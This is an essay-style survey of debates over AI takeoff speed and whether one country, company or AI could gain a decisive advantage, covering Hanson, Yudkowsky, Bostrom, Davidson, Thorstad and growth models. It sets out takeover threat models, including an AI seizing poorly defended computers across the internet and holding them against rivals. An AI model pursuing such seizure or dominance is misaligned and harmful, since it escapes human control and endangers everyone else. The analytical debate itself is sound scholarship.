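1. No other technology can stop it in practice, and neither can simple measures such as hiding and infiltration.
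2. The owner is far enough ahead to prevent anyone from developing the same thing or a competitor to it.
3. The owner can detect attempts to do so.
4. The owner is clearly willing to use it to gain dominance, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally.

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it could not enforce control over their development worldwide. The nuclear powers later managed to discourage others from acquiring them, but no one power came to dominate. Sandberg expected that superintelligence would not let one group dominate either, for the similar reason that there would be plenty of earlier research, competing groups and early prototypes.

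An atomic bomb doesn't help anyone design better bombs, which weakens the comparison. The Americans' four-year head start gave them a bigger arsenal but no growing ability to stay ahead, whereas a machine that improves its own successors might give its makers that ability.

Sandberg argued in an earlier post that as long as groups range continuously from strongest to weakest, even the strongest has near-equals and many weaker groups that could ally against it. The danger he saw was a secret jump that lets one group separate itself from the rest before they can react. He therefore thought that all the groups would do well to demand openness from one another.

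### Leaving most people behind

Benford thought that most of humanity would not take part. A small segment might "take off beyond view", but it would still have to protect its food, power and physical safety from the rest, who would be envious and outraged. It could control physical things only by dealing with the majority, who would otherwise barely notice that anything had happened. Vinge disagreed with him only about that dependence. He found it plausible that the new beings would soon have their own infrastructure, and if they did, both Benford's safeguard and Sandberg's argument from trade would be much weaker.

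Vinge replied to Sandberg that geography would matter less. He imagined something like a third world scattered through every country, perhaps city block by city block, and expected this to cause severe social strain. In the past, latecomers could go straight to the next generation of equipment, while countries that had invested heavily in the current one were reluctant to scrap it. Vinge doubted that latecomers would keep this advantage, because he expected new technologies to be so much better and so easy to install that even owners of vast old systems would have to switch.

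Sandberg returned to the subject in 2000, after finding that one of the objections most persuasive to first-year students was that some people would go on while others stayed behind. Money transfers would not help people who stayed behind because of their values or lack of ambition. He thought it fine for people to refuse, provided they knew what they were refusing.

Bostrom took the possibility of a single winner more seriously than Sandberg did. In 1998 he wrote that economics might predict the behaviour of competing agents, but that he suspected there might not be any. *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) defined the alternative, a singleton, as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which could be a world government, a dictatorship or a machine. *Superintelligence* (2014) added the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one group dominate the world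 completely. Bostrom thought the likelihood of such a lead depended on how long the step from roughly human ability to superintelligence takes. If it takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the next one starts, but if it takes decades, several projects will probably be under way at the same time.

### UberTool

Hanson (1999), in *Dreams of Autarky*, argued that futurists habitually expect too much self-sufficiency, or autarky. He saw this mistake in plans for space colonies and for refrigerator-sized factories that can make any ordinary product, and in the idea of a "local singularity", in which a small group improves its technology so quickly that it takes over the world before anyone can stop it. People are rich, he argued, because of a worldwide division of labour. Designing smaller chips keeps getting harder, for example, and the industry manages it because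 a richer world can spend more on the problem. When regions were isolated, the smaller ones grew more slowly. A local singularity would need an area of technology that can advance without help from other areas and is powerful enough to take over the world by itself, and Hanson knew of none.

Yudkowsky's view was closer to his at the time than it later became. Yudkowsky replied on the mailing list that a sudden takeover would probably require at least a small country or a very large laboratory, and more likely a large country. He made an exception for the case where artificial intelligence could already do part of the design work.

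By 2008 that exception had become the main issue. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether a single AI project could suddenly leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp. Tools often help to improve other tools, and sometimes a set of tools improves itself in a loop. UberTool thinks it has found an exceptionally good set. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, use them only to make its own toolmakers more productive, and continue until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

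Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart led a team devoted to that idea, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson could hardly imagine a better candidate for UberTool, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that the plan would have succeeded even if Engelbart had been able to see modern software, because tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

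He then listed what makes competitors end up far apart or close together. The best firm pulls further ahead when past wins make the next one easier, when a few design choices determine most of the quality, or when someone can easily seize a valuable resource and defend it. The gap narrows when firms buy from one another, use common standards, or can see what their rivals are doing. Hanson noted that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other on Earth, but that farming and industry left far more winners. He thought this was mainly because information had begun to leak much more easily.

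Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added more, most importantly "recursivity", how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this, together with cumulative advantage, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. A mouse saves an engineer some time without changing the engineer's brain, whereas a program that improves its own design also gets better at making further improvements. Yudkowsky also pointed out that an AI could seize poorly defended computers across the internet and then hold them against other AIs, a way to claim a resource first that no toolmaker ever had. He thought Engelbart was more willing to share the mouse with fellow scientists than AI projects with different values would be to share with each other.

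Hanson was not sure that he understood recursivity, and he did not see why an AI should gain more from past success than a team of people with good tools. Engelbart's failure is evidence against confident plans of this kind, but it is one case, and every step of his loop depended on human minds. In his reply, Yudkowsky identifies a difference that could matter enormously, but he does not show how large it is. A recursive loop can slow down like any other if each improvement in the program makes the next one harder to find.

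### One country against the rest of the world

Tom Davidson treated the same dispute as a question about economic growth in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He supposes that AI can eventually do both mental and physical work, so that an economy can turn its output into more workers. If that leads to runaway growth, size itself becomes an advantage. Take two countries that do not trade or copy, each following the runaway equation dy/dt = y², one starting at 1 and the other at 0.5:

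| Time | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 101 |

Under steady exponential growth the ratio would have stayed at 2 for ever.

One objection Davidson considers is that countries that trade grow together, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow a trading bloc of all other countries. It would need more than half of that output. He thinks a leader in AI might reach that share, since Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, although Britain started from a far smaller share. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

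Another objection, from Hanson, concerns self-sufficiency. No country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson gives the example of the Dutch company ASML, whose discoveries the Americans would have to repeat. He grants that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. But he argues that a country with most of the world's economy would still have most of it afterwards, and that if output doubled every few weeks, it would soon make up the loss. This answer assumes that a leader cut off from trade would suffer no more than other countries, and that it could replace the missing steps in its supply chain, even if doing so were expensive.

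Davidson finds the spread of technology to other countries the hardest objection to answer. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training methods that American companies had developed, and OpenAI made its o1 model easier to imitate just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with computing time. Superintelligent software would also be most valuable in combination with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. For example, American systems might direct German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if its government made a large, coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading, against the wishes of companies that would profit from selling it.

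It would be even harder for a single company to overtake the rest of the world. Davidson imagines a firm that has a monopoly on the best AI and has acquired $1 trillion of machinery, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If rivals will catch up in nine months, the firm must double its machinery every month, since nine doublings would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AI could do all human work, so he thought the company would probably fail.

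In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued that Davidson had greatly overestimated how much technology would diffuse. People leak, spy and take products apart at human speed, so if one country were progressing at a hundred times the normal pace, its rivals would still need months or years to copy a product, which would be obsolete by then. Spying would also yield less, because humans would no longer hold the important secrets. Kokotajlo thought that even a country as small as Israel could outgrow everyone with a six-month lead, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it.

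Davidson asked why copying should speed up less than inventing, when copying is easier and both sides have AI to help. The result of the leader-and-follower formula depends heavily on how much copying speeds up. In one case, a follower closes 20% of the gap each year and so settles at two thirds of the leader's level. If the difference in growth rates becomes a hundred times larger and copying gets no faster, the follower falls to about 2% of the leader's level. If copying also becomes a hundred times faster, the follower stays at two thirds.

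The two had been imagining different followers. Kokotajlo meant countries with no superintelligence, or only a much weaker one, while Davidson meant countries that could buy or build nearly the same thing. Davidson conceded that if software improved explosively, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster. But he expected the software explosion to reach its limits eventually, after which the followers would have roughly equal AI and perhaps years of industrial growth in which to catch up. Kokotajlo expected the industrial phase to overlap with the software phase and to end too soon for that. They also disagreed about bargaining power. Davidson pointed out that ASML could refuse a bad offer from the leading laboratory and wait six months for the next one, while Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy out ASML's suppliers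 or bribe its staff. By the end, Davidson found a takeover by one company more plausible than he had before, though he still thought it probably wouldn't happen.

### When leads fade and when they grow

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, models a lead that can either grow or shrink. The model has a leading and a trailing bloc with two main gaps between them, one in the quality of their AI and one in how widely they use it. Without feedback between the gaps, both would close, because rivals copy and markets fill up. But wider use gives the leader experience that improves its AI, and better AI leads to wider use. The gaps grow when the product of the two feedback strengths exceeds the product of the two closing rates.

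Suppose the quality gap closes by 15% a year and the gap in use by 20%. The lead then grows only if the product of the two feedbacks exceeds the product of these rates, 0.03. If both feedbacks are 0.15, their product is 0.0225 and the lead fades. Raising both to 0.20 gives a product of 0.04, and the lead grows by about 2.7% a year, which doubles it in 26 years. A lead can therefore keep growing without any self-improving AI, but it can also grow too slowly for the leader to dominate anyone.

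Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with randomly chosen settings. The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs. Between 39% and 62% of runs ended with the leader at least a hundred times richer within 20 years, depending on how long the head start lasted and how quickly investment followed it. In the remaining runs the lead grew but was modest, averaging an income advantage of about 30% after 20 years.

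These percentages can't serve as probabilities, and Sytsma does not offer them as forecasts. One setting controls how fast a gap in AI quality closes or widens by itself, and he drew it evenly from the range −0.30 to +0.50. Any positive value makes the leader pull away in this model, so this setting alone makes five eighths of the runs diverge. It was positive in 96% of the runs that reached the hundredfold gap. The simulations do show that the cause of the gap matters for anyone hoping to catch up. Medium-strength restrictions on the leader's access to chips and infrastructure, imposed once it was five times richer, prevented the hundredfold gap in 68% of the cases without self-reinforcing AI and in 6% of the cases with it.

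### Riches and domination

In the same online discussion, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, told Davidson that a country that owned nearly everything might still be unable to make others obey. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and a thousand times that of North Korea, but the United States cannot dominate either, because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Davidson admitted that he had overlooked this, but answered that such a lead in wealth would bring a lead in technology, which at some point would probably let the leader remove the other side's ability to retaliate. Another commenter added that the leader could move most of its industry into space, so that a nuclear attack on its territory would matter far less.

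Nuclear weapons, which Sandberg used 27 years earlier as an example of failed dominance, now appear in the debate as an obstacle to it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it could undermine a nuclear power's threat to retaliate, and that other states could keep pace if it improved gradually. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large enough lead in AI could let one side disarm the other.

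Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is among those who expect a short lead to be enough. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his statement that "a lead of mere months could be decisive." *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues instead that leads in AI erode quickly, partly because computation keeps getting more efficient. Both could be partly right because, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests, very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over rivals who have today's systems but not over rivals who are only slightly behind.

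A rival who believed the leader was about to win would also have a strong reason to attack first. In his 1998 replies, Vinge described a scenario in which two states each run a military programme to build a superhuman mind, both convinced that whoever finishes first wins for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and the race comes down to its final hours, when both take very big risks. Vinge thought this might be a real extinction event.

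## The argument that greater intelligence need not mean runaway growth

The race that Vinge feared would be decided in its final hours only if the first superhuman machine left everyone else behind almost at once. Vinge expected this to happen because smarter minds would build still smarter ones at ever shorter intervals. In his 1998 comment, Hanson accepted that new and faster minds were probably coming but doubted that each gain in intelligence would make the next one arrive sooner.

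### One per cent smarter

Hanson described a story that he thought lay behind many people's expectations. An engineer, working alone, repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1% smarter. Being 1% smarter makes it work 1% faster, so a job that took 101 days now takes 100. If the first redesign takes a month, the second takes 1/1.01 of a month, the third 1/1.01², and so on. Infinitely many redesigns therefore take only 101 months in total, and the engineer becomes infinitely intelligent in less than nine years.

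The story assumes that each 1% gain in the engineer's intelligence is as hard to achieve as the last. Hanson thought each gain would be harder, because the easiest improvements come first. The outcome depends on how much harder the gains become. In the table below, every step still adds 1%, so the engineer needs about 70 steps to double its intelligence.

| Rise in difficulty per step | Months for first doubling | Second | Third | Long run |
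|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 25 | 13 | Infinite after 101 months |
| 0.5% | 59 | 42 | 30 | Infinite after 202 months |
| 1% | 70 | 70 | 70 | Doubles at a steady pace for ever |
| 2% | 100 | 200 | 398 | Each doubling takes about twice as long as the last |

Hanson gave several examples of gains that did not lead to ever faster gains. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls off. Factory workers get quicker with practice, but by less and less. Average IQ scores rose a great deal during the twentieth century, but at a steady pace. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Hanson thought this was because design work had become harder as engineers became better equipped.

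None of these learners could rewrite its own learning mechanism, as a self-improving program might. Moore's law comes closest, and it describes steady exponential growth, like the third row of the table, rather than progress that fades. It is evidence against Vinge's ever shorter intervals but not against fast change.

Hanson then asked whether Vinge might be talking about economic growth. Suppose an economy grows by 3% a year, and one year everybody's thinking speeds up enough to raise output by half, from 100 to 150. Ten years later output is about 202 instead of 134, still 50% higher. The economy stays about 14 years ahead of where it would have been, but it still grows by 3% a year. Hanson concluded that a one-time gain in intelligence gives a one-time jump in output.

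This holds only if the gain happens once. Vinge predicted a long series of gains, so Hanson still needed his first argument, about rising difficulty, to show that the series would slow down. He also allowed that growth might speed up as the world economy gets bigger, in which case smarter minds would speed up growth by enlarging the economy. But that process had been going on for thousands of years, and he saw no reason to expect faster acceleration than had already occurred.

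### Faster processors

On the mailing list, Hanson took Vinge to be claiming that progress speeds up as the processors behind it get faster. He objected that progress had sped up enormously over the previous hundred thousand years, although human neurons had not become any faster. He added that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on the pace of progress.

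In an exchange of posts with colleagues, Finney replied that many things affect progress, and that computers might have to pass a threshold before they mattered. He suggested comparing the total power of all computers with that of all human brains. In 1998 computers were still a tiny part of the combined total, but on existing trends they would make up most of it within a few decades. If they also had problem-solving methods as good as people's, the world's ability to solve problems might then grow thousands or millions of times over. This is a good answer to the second problem, because nobody would expect such a small share to have a large effect.

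Hanson accepted it as a plausible way to think about growth. He calculated that if total computing power kept growing at its existing rate and came to dominate the economy, output might double every two years. He wasn't sure this was as fast as Vinge meant, but it would still be more than 40% a year, far faster than any large economy has grown.

In Yudkowsky's version, the doubling time shrinks. Human engineers take two years to double the speed of computers. Computers as capable as people then take over the engineering. They also need two years of thinking time for the next doubling, but they think twice as fast, so it takes one calendar year. The next takes six months, and the series reaches infinite speed after four years.

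Hanson answered that the number of people in the world had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time of computers. The number of people working on hardware had grown too, he said, and he asked whether anyone had figures for that. He doubted that doubling the number of researchers would halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky said he had meant the scenario only to illustrate positive feedback. He did not consider it a plausible future, because nothing justified the endless two-year doublings and it left out improvements in the quality of thought. He estimated that the real transition would take between an hour and a year.

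### More's surge

More objected to two further steps, from human-level machines to superintelligence and from superintelligence to a changed world. He agreed that once people had built a mind as good as their own, they could easily make it run faster. But a very fast human mind would still have limited imagination and trouble with long chains of reasoning. It would also have to run experiments and wait for the results. A group of people can already think faster than any one of them by dividing up a problem.

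More also pointed out that human-level intelligence already exists in humans, and that researchers on the mind had not managed to raise it. He saw no reason why machines should do better. This is his weakest argument, because developers can copy a program, inspect it in full and test a thousand altered versions overnight, while people cannot do this with their brains. His general point, that speed is no substitute for better ideas about intelligence, does not depend on this comparison with humans.

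More's second doubt was that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of companies, people and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains began to appear, because they first had to reorganise their work. He expected the effect to depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people. A few would make little difference, while millions working together would bring "impressively swift improvements" but still no sudden break. Millions is the more likely case, since software is cheap to copy.

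More's forecast of a surge is mainly a claim about speed. He expected superintelligence eventually, but denied that the old rules would disappear within weeks or even years.

Vinge still thought the transition would probably be extremely fast, for the reason he had given in 1993, that minds able to run faster simulations make faster progress. He added that a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one. He then offered the sceptics an argument that none of them had made. He imagined someone in 2050 having to explain why it had been obvious all along that no singularity would occur. His candidate explanation was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", according to which the performance of even the best possible software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same amount of performance. A machine a million times more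 powerful than today's would gain only twice as much as one a thousand times more powerful, and exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in what they can do.

In September 1998 Vinge ranked a future without a singularity, because people fail to manage complex software, as the second most likely outcome, behind a very abrupt takeoff. He did not claim that it would happen, and he admitted that he had no measure of how good software is. He would bet against a singularity if people went on engineering software step by step, but he thought one was probably on its way if powerful systems came to depend on unpredictable methods more like biology. Today's AI systems, which developers train, fit the second description.

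### The worst investment anyone makes

A few months before the exchange, Hanson (1998) worked out in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* what a technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow explosively. His model counts everything that helps make what people want as capital, including machines and skills. Capital can also make more capital, at a rate called its rate of return. Savers supply capital and investment projects use it.

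Hanson thought that technology changes the list of possible projects, while human nature determines how much people will save for a given return. He ranked the projects from best to worst. Investors fund them in that order until the next project would return too little to persuade anyone to save more. The return on the last project funded sets the return for the whole market.

Hanson argued that, because investors compete, a new technology will not speed up growth just by making the best projects more profitable. Suppose investors usually earn 5%, and a project would return 5% if started now and 15% if everyone waited ten years. Nobody owns the right to start it later, so anyone who waits will find that a rival has already begun. Somebody therefore starts it at 5%, and the race to be first uses up the extra value. Microsoft's dominance in operating systems in 1998 gave it many attractive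 investments, but it had won that position in an open race in which its rivals tried harder because the prize was so large. If investors foresee a technology that makes a moderate number of projects far more profitable, it may have no effect on growth.

A technology has to improve the worst project to speed up growth, so it has to be useful almost everywhere. Hanson used electricity to illustrate how hard that is. If the cost of generating it fell almost to zero, the economy would change little in the short term, because most of what consumers pay is for transporting it.

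The model has four equations:

- r = p + a·g. Savers want a return r that covers their impatience p, plus something for growth in consumption per person g, weighted by their aversion to risk a.
- A = A(s). If people devote a fraction s of capital to making more capital, the worst project yields a total return of A.
- r = i·A. The investor keeps only a fraction i of that return, because others copy the idea or benefit in some other way.
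- g + n = s·A. Growth per person plus population growth n equals the fraction saved times its return.

For 1995, Hanson took p as 3%, n as 1.4%, a as 1, i as 0.5 and s as 0.34. Combining the first, third and fourth equations gives A = (p − a·n)/(i − a·s) = 1.6%/0.16, or 10%. The investor's return is half of that, 5%. Total growth is 0.34 × 10%, or 3.4%, and subtracting population growth leaves 2% per person.

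The paper's own formula for g contains a slip. It gives 3.4% for these figures, which is g + n. The correct version is g = (s·p − i·n)/(i − a·s), and it gives 2%. Hanson's conclusions survive, because both formulas shoot up as a·s approaches i. With the other figures fixed, the model behaves as follows:

| Fraction of capital saved | Return the worst project must yield | Growth per person |
|---|---|---|
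| 0.34 | 10% | 2% |
| 0.40 | 16% | 5% |
| 0.45 | 32% | 13% |
| 0.49 | 160% | 77% |

When the saving rate is low, better technology mostly makes people save more, and the return hardly changes. When the rate is near 0.5, people will save little more however high the return, so better projects directly raise returns and speed up growth. Hanson called these the slow and fast modes of the economy.

Hanson stated three conditions for very fast growth. Investments must on balance benefit people other than the investors, so that i is less than 1. The fraction saved must be close to i. And the worst project that anyone undertakes must yield a very large return. The second condition follows from the third, since a very high return on the worst project pushes saving up towards its limit. The obstacle is the third condition, and Hanson saw no technology that had met it.

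He thought all new technologies together might meet it in time. He calculated how close saving had come to its limit at four dates and got 13% in 1750, 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. Continuing the line gives 100% around 2150, so he judged it possible, though not obvious, that existing trends would lead to an economic singularity about then. (He later used a much longer record of growth to forecast a far earlier speed-up.)

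The date depends heavily on the assumed growth rates. Hanson calculated these percentages from those rates, dividing g + n by p + g, instead of observing them directly. If population stopped growing while consumption per person still rose by 2% a year, the figure would drop to 40%, below its level in 1905. Sandberg noted that same year that most models projected world population levelling off within about a century.

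Whether advanced AI could meet the third condition depends on how much human work it can do. Hanson was thinking of technologies such as the computer, which improve some forms of capital and leave the rest as bottlenecks. Machines that could do any job would be different because they would make human skill cheaper, and by Hanson's figures about two thirds of income goes to human capital. In his comment, Hanson acknowledges something close to this when he mentions spurts of growth once "human" capital no longer has to reproduce at biological speed. The paper is therefore strong evidence against a singularity caused by one clever invention, but much weaker evidence against one caused by a general substitute for workers.

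### What an explosion needs

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers stated the assumption that Hanson had questioned, calling it the proportionality thesis. It holds that any gain in intelligence brings a matching gain in skill at designing intelligent machines. If a system is 10% smarter than its designer, it can build one at least 10% smarter than itself, and so on. If each cycle takes the same time, growth is exponential, as in the third row of the engineer's table. Chalmers thought that denying the thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument, and in 2012 he said he was mildly disappointed that none of 27 commentators had concentrated on it. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, published in 2013, also made the returns on reinvested thinking the key issue.

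The most thorough criticism of the thesis came from the philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but rejects the hypothesis that self-improving machines will then get smarter at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He stresses how much growth this requires. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even doubling every two years would take 20. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

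Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

1. Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and sustained growth of this sort is an extraordinary claim.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, for example, the semiconductor industry needed an eighteenfold rise in research effort to keep Moore's law going.
3. A process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. If nine tenths of an algorithm's work can speed up and the rest cannot, the whole becomes at most ten times faster.
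4. Physical limits intervene. The best transistors are only about ten atoms across, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
5. Intelligence seems to rise much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, exponential increases in computing have brought only steady, linear gains.

Thorstad's fifth reason is close to Vinge's Counterpoint, and he supports it with data. He writes that the number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but that hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

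But whether growth is linear depends on the scale. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains the same number of points each year therefore improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds of winning. Intelligence has no agreed unit, as Thorstad acknowledges, so the data cannot show that it grows slowly in the sense that matters for building the next machine. He answers that defenders of the singularity hypothesis should produce a measure on which progress has been exponential and explain why that measure matters.

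Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, whose design ability was only somewhat above average but led to the computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that one case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, cannot show that the thesis holds through many rounds of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so the example concerns design ability rather than intelligence in general.

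In Bostrom's more detailed 2014 argument, a system's rate of improvement is the effort applied to improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth runs away. Bostrom suggested that recalcitrance does fall, because computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, as the eighteenfold rise shows, and that intelligence had not kept pace with capacity.

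Thorstad's first reply to Bostrom is weaker than it seems. Between 1971 and 2014 chips went through about 21 doublings, so research effort had to rise by about 14% from one doubling to the next. Suppose machines did all the research, and every doubling of their capacity doubled the research they could do. Each doubling would then need 14% more work than the last but have twice the effort behind it, so it would take only 57% as long, and Moore's law would speed up. His case against Bostrom therefore rests mostly on the second reply, that intelligence lags behind hardware, and on the work machines could not do themselves, such as building the factories.

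### Harder but still faster

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, made the same point in general terms. Under Nicholas Kruus's *Summary* of the paper, one of them disputed Thorstad's claim in a blog post that the pace must slow if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last. The commenter objected that the research AI systems produce may grow faster than the difficulty does. The second row of the engineer's table is an example. The commenter thought the strongest argument avoided the concept of intelligence altogether. If AI research makes a researcher's work cheap enough quickly enough, the amount of research can grow at a runaway pace, and machines may do orders of magnitude more intellectual labour than people, however smart each machine is.

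The same commenter questioned the demand for extraordinary evidence. Some estimates of economic history show growth speeding up over thousands of years, so continued acceleration might be the ordinary claim if those estimates are accurate.

A second discussion followed Riley Harris's *Summary against the singularity hypothesis* on the same site. One commenter objected that standard growth models predict runaway growth once AI can replace workers in most tasks, even if ideas keep getting harder to find. A reply defending the paper said that it had never presented diminishing returns as decisive, only as one of five reasons for doubt, and that believers needed a strong argument to overcome them. The reply also distinguished accelerated growth, which has moved to a higher rate, from accelerating growth, whose rate keeps rising. An economy whose growth rose from 2% to 20% a year and stayed there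 would have accelerated growth, which would not count as a singularity.

Others cared less about the distinction. One proposed to call it a singularity if the economy grew more than tenfold in a decade, which takes about 26% growth a year. Steady growth at that rate would meet this definition but not Thorstad's. Commenters under Kruus's post had similarly disagreed over why the growth has to be sustained. A defender of the paper said that world population growth from 1800 to 2000 was impressive but hardly comparable to crossing the edge of a black hole. The critic thought the break would come as soon as people were no longer the smartest agents, even if growth after that were only exponential.

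Defenders of fast progress often build diminishing returns into their own models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that the number of researchers has been growing by 4% a year and technology by 1.25%. At those rates, the number of researchers rises about ninefold each time technology doubles. An AI workforce that only doubled with each doubling of technology would speed up progress in chips but would fall behind in the economy as a whole. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a sceptical paper, cites an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years and contrasts this with the doubling that believers in transformative AI would expect. But in models like the one in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, research productivity also falls, and progress speeds up because the amount of research rises faster than productivity falls.

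The dispute is then about whether improvements in AI expand research capacity by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an intelligence explosion occurs only if they do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the returns to research on the most advanced AI are hard to estimate well.

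### How short a cycle can get

Most of More's objections, and Thorstad's about factories and materials, concern how long things take. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows why this matters even to someone who rejects the argument from rising difficulty. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the time each cycle of improvement takes the generation time. He proves that, however large the improvement per cycle, growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

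Hanson's engineer depends on this kind of shrinking. Its thousandth redesign takes only about two minutes. If no redesign could take less than a day, because the engineer has to test the result, it would reach that limit after about 98 months, when it would be 30 times as intelligent as at the start. From then on it would improve by 1% a day. The runaway would be over, but its intelligence would still double every 70 days and grow almost fortyfold in a year.

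Ord also found that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming vertical. If each cycle takes a month and the gains are a doubling, then a fourfold rise, then an eightfold rise and so on, the total gain after a year is a factor of about 3 × 10²³, but the equation never reaches infinity in a finite time. He expects any period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when the cycle cannot get any shorter. His result makes a literal singularity less likely, but it does not imply that an explosion would be slow.

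Thorstad thinks slower growth would weaken the best-known argument that AI could destroy humanity. Rivals would have more time to compete with the first superintelligence, and people would have more time to learn and react, so those who fear a single dominant machine would need a stronger argument that one would emerge. More's surge would allow this extra time if it lasted for decades. Rivals and people would have far less time if an engineer limited to one redesign a day still doubled in intelligence every 70 days.

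## Economic models of when growth runs away

Hanson's self-improving engineer speeds up or slows down depending on whether ability rises faster than difficulty. Growth economists put that race into one equation:

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

In the equation dS/dt = S^(1−β), S is the level of a technology, such as the quality of AI software, and dS/dt is the speed at which it improves. β measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. This is Sandberg's equation with 1 − β in place of the exponent φ. The growth rate is S^(−β), so growth runs away if β is negative, is exponential if β is zero and slows down if β is positive. When β is negative, a technology that starts at 1 reaches infinity at t = −1/β, which is very far off if β is only just below zero.

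Economists' estimates of β for real technologies are usually positive, which rules out runaway growth if research effort is fixed. If the technology does a share f of the research itself, effort grows as S^f. Speed is then S^f × S^(1−β), and growth runs away if f is greater than β. A program that does all its own research has f = 1, so its growth runs away whenever β is below 1, even if each improvement is harder to find than the last. At β = 1 it grows exponentially, and above that its growth rate falls.

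Small changes in a model's feedback can therefore change the whole outcome, and the models in Sandberg's review cover the full range of results. The inventor Ray Kurzweil assumed that computing speed is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing speed. This feedback produces only exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, but nothing becomes infinite at any date. Moravec described the same feedback and differed only in assuming that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing speed by a constant factor. If a fixed number of people do the research, computers then get faster exponentially, as in Moore's law. If the computers do the research, their speed follows 1/(1 − t) and reaches infinity at t = 1.

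### Machines that replace workers

Very fast growth doesn't require machines that improve themselves or are even smarter than people. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson assumed that computers would keep getting cheaper at a steady pace, as they had for decades, and added only that they would become able to do people's jobs. At first, computers are so expensive that they take just the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage. People in the remaining jobs earn more, because cheaper computers make their work more valuable. Later, computers do most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices. Hanson found that the economy's growth rate would rise tenfold or more.

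The reason is that an economy can build more machines out of its own output but can't build more workers. A stripped-down formula shows the effect:

g = (a + m·p) / (1 − k − m)

In this formula, g is the growth rate of output, a is general technical progress, p is the rate at which computers get cheaper, and k and m are the shares of income that go to ordinary machinery and to computers. If a is 0.5%, p is 30%, k is 30% and m is 5%, the economy grows by 2%/0.65, or about 3% a year. If computers then take over enough jobs to raise their share to 40%, growth becomes 12.5%/0.30, or about 42% a year. The numerator rises because cheaper computers add more to growth, and the denominator shrinks because the economy depends less on workers, whose number is fixed.

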